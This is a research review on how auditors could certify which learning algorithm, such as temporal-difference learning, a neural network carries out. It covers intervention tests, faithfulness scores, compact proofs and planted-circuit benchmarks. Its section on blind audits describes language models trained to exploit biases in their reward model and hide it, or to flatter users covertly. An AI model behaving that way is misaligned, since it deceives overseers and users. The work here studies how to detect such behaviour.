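General damage could produce a similar pattern, because longer answers leave more room for error. If an intervention lowered the reliability of each step from 99% to 95%, accuracy on one-step answers would barely change, but the chance of getting 20 steps right would fall from 82% to 36%. A fairer comparison would use long tasks in which success is nearly certain, such as copying a long passage.

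Xu and colleagues warn that their interventions are preliminary and don't conclusively show causation. They note that probes trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing a very large activation in an early layer could disrupt all later computation, even if it has nothing to do with value.

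Even if the neurons turn out to encode value, that value would be the model's chance of answering correctly. The differences between successive forecasts in any series fit the definition of a TD error. When the forecast chance of rain rises from 30% to 80%, the difference is 0.5, but the forecaster may not have learned anything about forecasting. TD learning requires using the difference to change the estimate for the earlier state, so that the next forecast from a similar state is better.

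### Does the error change the next estimate?

If a model uses TD learning, adding $c$ to the TD error for an action should make the later value of that action higher by $\alpha c$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the value is 4, the error is 3 and the step size is 0.1. The updated value would be 4.3 without the intervention and $4.3 + 0.1c$ with it. Researchers can test this by changing the error only once, right after the reward, and reading the value when the same state comes up again.

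| Change to the error signal | Error | Later value if the model learns from the signal | Later value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Doubled | 6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Reversed | −3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The values of unrelated actions should stay where they were.

The experiments on Llama came close to this test, but Demircan and colleagues changed the feature before every choice, at the same word from which the model then produced its action. The change could therefore have affected that action directly, without altering what Llama had learned. Scaling the feature also weakened the match with values in later blocks. But general disruption could have the same effect, and a weaker overall match doesn't show that the value of a particular action moved by the right amount.

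Layers run in order, so an error that first appears in block 34 can change value estimates only in later blocks, and those estimates can't feed into the next error in block 34. Ordinary Q-learning needs that feedback, since each of its 60 updates in a two-step game builds on the previous ones. The fitted Q-learner therefore can't be a literal description of what happens in that block.

Llama could still run batch TD with one update per layer, like the construction by Wang and colleagues. The TD error for a given transition should then change from layer to layer, usually shrinking as the value estimates improve. Researchers could look for this by tracking the error for one surprising reward across layers, and by changing that error in one layer to see whether the value estimates in the next few layers change in proportion.

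Researchers could first try the procedure on a small transformer whose weights are known to implement TD. If the test found the right proportions there but not in Llama, the method would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

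## Could such findings support an audit of the algorithm a model executes?

Such findings come close to supporting an audit of a small linear-attention network, since the evidence on the three-layer network that learned temporal-difference (TD) learning covers most of what an auditor would need. They could not support an audit of a large language model, because the work on Llama did not test whether changing a TD error moves the model's later value estimates by the right amount. In both cases, it is also unclear how often an auditor using these methods would certify the wrong algorithm.

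### What the auditor would certify

The auditor would claim that, on a named class of inputs, a specified procedure produces the model's output. This excludes a learned policy that merely agrees with the procedure on the test prompts. Let $f$ be the network, $A$ the procedure, $\mathcal{X}$ the class of inputs and $z$ one of the procedure's intermediate quantities, such as a TD error. The claim is that for every input $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$, every such quantity and every replacement value $z'$ in a stated range,

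$$\left|\,f(x;\ z \leftarrow z') - A(x;\ z \leftarrow z')\,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The arrow means the auditor overwrites $z$ with $z'$ in both the network and the procedure, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If $z'$ is the value $z$ already had, the formula only requires matching outputs.

An auditor who certifies only a model's behaviour doesn't look at intermediate quantities, so the audit takes much less work. If the model answers acceptably on all of 3,000 randomly drawn prompts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.1% of such prompts. But this guarantee holds only for prompts drawn in the same way.

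Knowing the algorithm helps an auditor predict how the model will behave on other prompts, including those on which it will fail. For example, a network that runs TD with a fixed step size gives useless estimates once the features are large enough, and an auditor can calculate where that happens. A model can therefore be certified to run a particular algorithm and still perform badly, so anyone relying on it would probably want its performance certified too.

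### Steps of an audit

An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the procedure and its plausible rivals, precisely enough to run each as ordinary code.
2. Derive the intermediate quantities, and find inputs on which the rivals disagree.
3. Locate the quantities in the network, from the weights if possible and otherwise with probes.
4. Overwrite and remove each quantity, and compare the effect on the output with what each candidate predicts.
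5. Measure how much of the output the account explains, on prompts that played no part in finding it.
6. Search for counterexamples within the named class, using prompts designed to break the account.

The auditor should specify the competing hypotheses and their predictions before looking inside the network. Someone who tests 100 irrelevant components at the usual 5% level will find about five that seem to matter. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses a version of this problem. Researchers often scan many candidate mechanisms and refine their hypotheses as results come in, which can make ordinary fixed-sample estimates misleading. The paper proposes error bounds that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops.

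### The three-layer TD network

Wang and colleagues did the early steps thoroughly. They constructed weights that implement TD and weights that implement its closest rival, the residual-gradient method, which also adjusts the value of the next state. The TD construction specifies where each TD error should be, and the trained weights matched this construction.

The weights are simple enough that we can work out what an intervention should do. In the earlier example, state A leads to B with no reward, B leads to the end with a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. After the first layer, the TD error for the move from A to B is 0.9. Suppose an auditor adds 0.5 to this error, then reads the values of A and B by using each in turn as the query.

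| Candidate | A after layer 2 | B after layer 2 | A after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD as constructed | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TD that recalculates its errors from the rewards | 1.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Residual-gradient method | 1.4 | −0.26 | 0.27 |

The value of B distinguishes TD from the residual-gradient method, and the last column distinguishes two versions of TD. An ordinary program keeps the rewards and recalculates each error, so it would correct the value of 1.4, which is too high. The constructed network overwrites each reward with the current error, so it no longer has the rewards it would need to make this correction. An auditor who expected ordinary TD would wrongly reject the network. The specification must therefore include how the procedure stores its quantities as well as its update rule.

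To measure how much of the output TD explains, Wang and colleagues compared the trained networks with batch TD on their value estimates, the linear weights that best reproduce those estimates, and the sensitivity of each estimate to the query state's features. They chose TD's step size by training a network in which it was the only free parameter, so they did not tune it to imitate the transformer. The difference in values approached zero, and the similarity scores for the weights and sensitivities came close to 1. This held for networks with one to four layers, and for a larger test with eight features and 60 transitions per prompt.

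The published weights would still not be enough to certify a particular network, because they are rescaled averages over many training runs. An average can look cleaner than any of the individual networks, and without the original scale an auditor couldn't predict when the estimates would diverge.

The small leftover weights may be harmless on features of ordinary size but could dominate on large ones. Each layer of linear attention is a cubic function of its input, so three layers can produce terms of up to the 27th power. The named class of inputs therefore needs a size limit, and the search for counterexamples should concentrate near that limit.

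Networks whose layers have separate weights match the construction less closely. In a three-layer version, the block of weights that handles next-state features weakened in the deeper layers, although the outputs stayed close to those of TD. This is harmless in the last layer, where the block affects only stored errors that no later layer uses, but that doesn't explain the middle layer. Wang and colleagues speculate that the layers take on slightly different roles and implement batch TD together. That may be right, but an auditor would have to write down the modified procedure and test it, rather than certify TD from the outputs alone.

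### The TD-error claim about Llama

Demircan and colleagues compared Q-learning with a short-sighted version of it and with a rule that repeats earlier choices, but not with planning or with a method that credits both choices directly with the final reward.

It is also uncertain where Llama represents the TD error, since the best-matching feature had a correlation of only 0.58 with it. The researchers found features using sparse autoencoders, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, casts doubt on how useful these are for finding known causal variables. When the researchers removed the best-matching feature from one block in the graph task, correlations with the TD error recovered quickly in the following blocks. Other parts of Llama may therefore carry or recalculate the same information. If so, a certificate for one feature would describe only part of the mechanism.

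The claim fails at the intervention step. Zeroing the feature made Llama play worse, but the researchers didn't measure whether changing an error shifts the later value by the predicted amount. They also acknowledge having no circuit-level account of how Llama would compute the errors or update the values.

| Step | Three-layer TD network | TD errors in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and rivals | Stands | Partly: important rivals are missing |
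| Quantities and telling inputs | Stands | Partly: few prompts separate the rivals |
| Location | Stands, from the weights | Partly: a moderate correlation |
| Intervention | Predictions follow from the weights | Fails: no test of the size of the effect |
| Share of output explained | Nearly all, on familiar prompts | Fails: Q-learning leaves most choices unpredicted |
| Counterexamples | Open, especially for large features | Open |

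Llama may still turn out to use something like TD. The table says only that an auditor couldn't certify it on this evidence.

### Testing the auditor on planted algorithms

Before trusting a certificate from such an audit, we would want to know how often the audit procedure gives the wrong answer on networks whose algorithm is already known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore test on networks in which they have planted a known circuit.

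Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into transformer weights. The compiled network runs a known algorithm, but its weights look unlike those of a trained network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on such networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

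In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow this gap by training new transformers to carry out the same computation as the compiled ones, with more realistic weights. During training they swapped internal activations between inputs and rewarded the network for responding as the planted program would. They also penalised any influence from parts outside the planted circuit. This training may make the networks too easy to audit, since it prepares them for the kind of swap an auditor would use. It is also unreliable. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied it to 30 further candidates, only 8 passed its check.

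*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports error rates for three automated methods for recovering the connections in a planted circuit, tested on 16 InterpBench networks. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of interventions on each connection, while CircuitLasso uses a penalty that favours few connections.

| Method | False connections per network | Missed connections per network |
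|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| EAP | 0.85 | about 2.2 |

The paper treats false connections as the more serious error in practice. For an algorithm audit, missed connections seem at least as worrying, because one could belong to a second mechanism that takes over on other inputs.

Sixteen networks are also too few. Even if a method made no mistakes on 16 randomly chosen networks, its true error rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 networks without a mistake. Some of the test networks should contain planted learning algorithms. Researchers could start with the hand-written weights for TD and the residual-gradient method, disguise them by the InterpBench method, and ask an auditor to tell them apart.

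### A high score can favour the wrong account

Step 5 needs a measure of how much an account explains. The usual one is faithfulness. To compute it, researchers keep the circuit named in the account, replace the signals from everything else, and measure how closely the output still matches that of the full model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the worse of two circuits can score higher on this measure.

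They took known circuits, swapped some of their parts for others, and compared pairs of equal size. For each pair, they asked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. For one task, predicting a later year, they counted correct completions instead. The table shows the share of pairs that the score ranked wrongly, for four tasks in pretrained language models. Each column uses a different replacement for the missing signals.

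| Task | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Predicting a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predicting a letter of an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros, the score was no better than a coin toss on the year task. Its errors could also be large. In one InterpBench network, altered circuits that scored higher than the planted one matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average.

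Geng and colleagues argue that the replacement itself causes part of the trouble, because the remaining parts receive unusual inputs and compute something they normally wouldn't. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors, which supports this argument, though the researchers had selected these cases.

Their test was biased toward the first column, because it evaluated every circuit on new prompts with the missing signals taken from another prompt. Some of the reversals involved differences well under one percentage point. But errors also occurred outside the artificial pairs. Among circuits produced by four automated methods, the score favored the wrong one in 13% to 24% of comparisons, even with signals from other prompts. An auditor should therefore report the score under several kinds of replacement, and shouldn't certify an account that scores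 best under only one.

### Proofs instead of tests

A proof can cover all of a model's inputs, not just the sample that tests cover. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out how one of the networks does this and confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

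Running a network on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs is feasible, and gives the network's exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of how such networks work to prove a lower bound on accuracy with far less computation. One proof uses the network's structure to show that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

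| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the fuller account of the mechanism | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The guarantees get weaker because the account isn't exact, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the account leaves out. If ten errors of 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but without further knowledge a proof has to allow for a sum of 1. The errors in this network also passed through several matrix multiplications, which made the worst case orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't add up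 in practice.

The theorem is about the model's behaviour, specifically its accuracy, and the mechanism is used only to shorten the proof. A short proof with a strong guarantee is still evidence for the proposed mechanism, because such a proof would be hard to find if the account of the mechanism were wrong. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that the account described more faithfully. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations produced by any method.

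An auditor could adapt this method to learning algorithms because it works with any score, including agreement with TD instead of accuracy. The three-layer TD network looks like a good candidate because it has no softmax and few weights, although its inputs are real numbers, so nobody could check them one by one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers guarantees over continuous regions of inputs, including guarantees about what happens when an auditor replaces internal signals within a given range. Its experiments used vision models. Either approach would face the problem of accumulating errors if extended to a language model with dozens of layers.

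### What blind audits have tested

In a blind audit, one team hides something in a model and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, they trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Several teams found the hidden objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed.

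*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a benchmark with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country. Another language model then investigated each version using different tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if one was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier targets, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of target. The investigator could also ignore or misread useful evidence that a tool produced.

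These exercises looked for objectives and behaviours, not algorithms, so they don't show that auditors can identify an algorithm without internal access. The right prompt can bring out a hidden behaviour, because the behaviour is something the model does. But if two algorithms give the same outputs on a whole class of inputs, no prompt from that class can tell them apart. The format of the exercises would still suit algorithms well, because it measures what auditors find when they don't know the answer and whether a tool helps them reach the right conclusion.

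### Objections and possible replies

Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations even for tiny networks, so an auditor may end up with several algorithms that pass every test. The auditor could certify the whole set, stating that the network runs one of these algorithms and none of those the tests excluded. If the remaining algorithms all give the same outputs throughout a specified class of prompts, this is enough to predict the model's behaviour there, but not on prompts outside the class, which are often the reason for wanting to know the algorithm. The auditor can narrow the set by testing the model on inputs where the algorithms differ, but the list of candidates will never be complete.

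A model may also switch between mechanisms. Suppose it runs TD on 99% of prompts and looks up a stored answer on the rest. A random sample of 300 prompts would have about a 5% chance of including no lookups. If the model looked up answers on only one prompt in a thousand, that chance would be about 74%. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing prompts that resemble the training data, since the model is most likely to use stored answers on those.

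Another safeguard is to check the intermediate quantities whenever the model is in use, and to treat the certificate as void for any prompt on which they don't match the algorithm's. This would have little point for the small TD network, because anyone who can calculate the right TD errors can also calculate the values without the network. It makes more sense for a model in which TD is one part of a larger computation. The certificate would also apply to only one set of weights. Gibson and colleagues' networks changed from one algorithm to another as training continued, so any further training would require a new audit.

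Auditing is harder when an agent learns through text that it writes and later rereads. A forward pass then carries out only one step of the learning, so certifying that step gives little assurance about the whole process. The auditor would have to treat the written text as part of the algorithm's memory.

The notes make the audit easier in one respect, because the auditor can edit them. Suppose an agent has written that Left is worth 4. It then receives 7 points, the episode ends, and it changes the note to 4.3, as TD with a step size of 0.1 would. The auditor repeats the run with the original note changed to 8. A TD learner would now write 7.9, while an agent that averages its full record would still write 4.3. The auditor also has to check whether the agent's later choices depend on the notes, because if they don't, its real learning happens somewhere else.

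Finally, outsiders often lack the weights, and without them they can't locate or overwrite anything in the activations. They could instead send the developer a list of candidates, prompts and predicted results, and have the developer run the tests. They would then have to trust the developer to be honest and to test the same model it deploys. With an open-weight model such as Llama, outsiders can run the tests themselves, so the main obstacle is the method.

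### Weaker audits

Excluding an algorithm is much easier than certifying one. The constructed TD network has two properties that anyone can test from its outputs. Doubling every reward in the prompt doubles every value estimate. Reordering the transitions leaves the estimates unchanged, because each layer sums over all transitions. A network that clearly violates either property on the named class isn't producing its output by this version of TD.

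Chen and colleagues excluded exact Thompson sampling in a similar way. Such a result rules out only the version of the algorithm that the auditor specified. A network that ran TD internally but distorted the result in its last layer would still fail the doubling test. The tests are also harder to apply to a language model that outputs choices instead of values, since doubling the rewards needn't change which option is best.

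An auditor could also aim to show only that a model does some learning from rewards in context. This might matter if a developer claimed that a deployed model doesn't adapt to rewards in its prompt. The auditor would toss a coin to decide which of two buttons gave more reward, then give the model a record in which it has tried each button equally often. Supplying the record is better than letting the model collect its own, because a model that explores badly might never find the better button even if it can learn from rewards.

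A model that ignores the rewards would choose the better button half the time. In 100 such tasks, the probability that it would do so at least 59 times is below 5%. A count that high would be evidence that the rewards influence the choice, but it would not show whether the model runs TD or any other named algorithm. A count near 50 is harder to interpret, because the same model might learn from the rewards if the prompt presented them differently.
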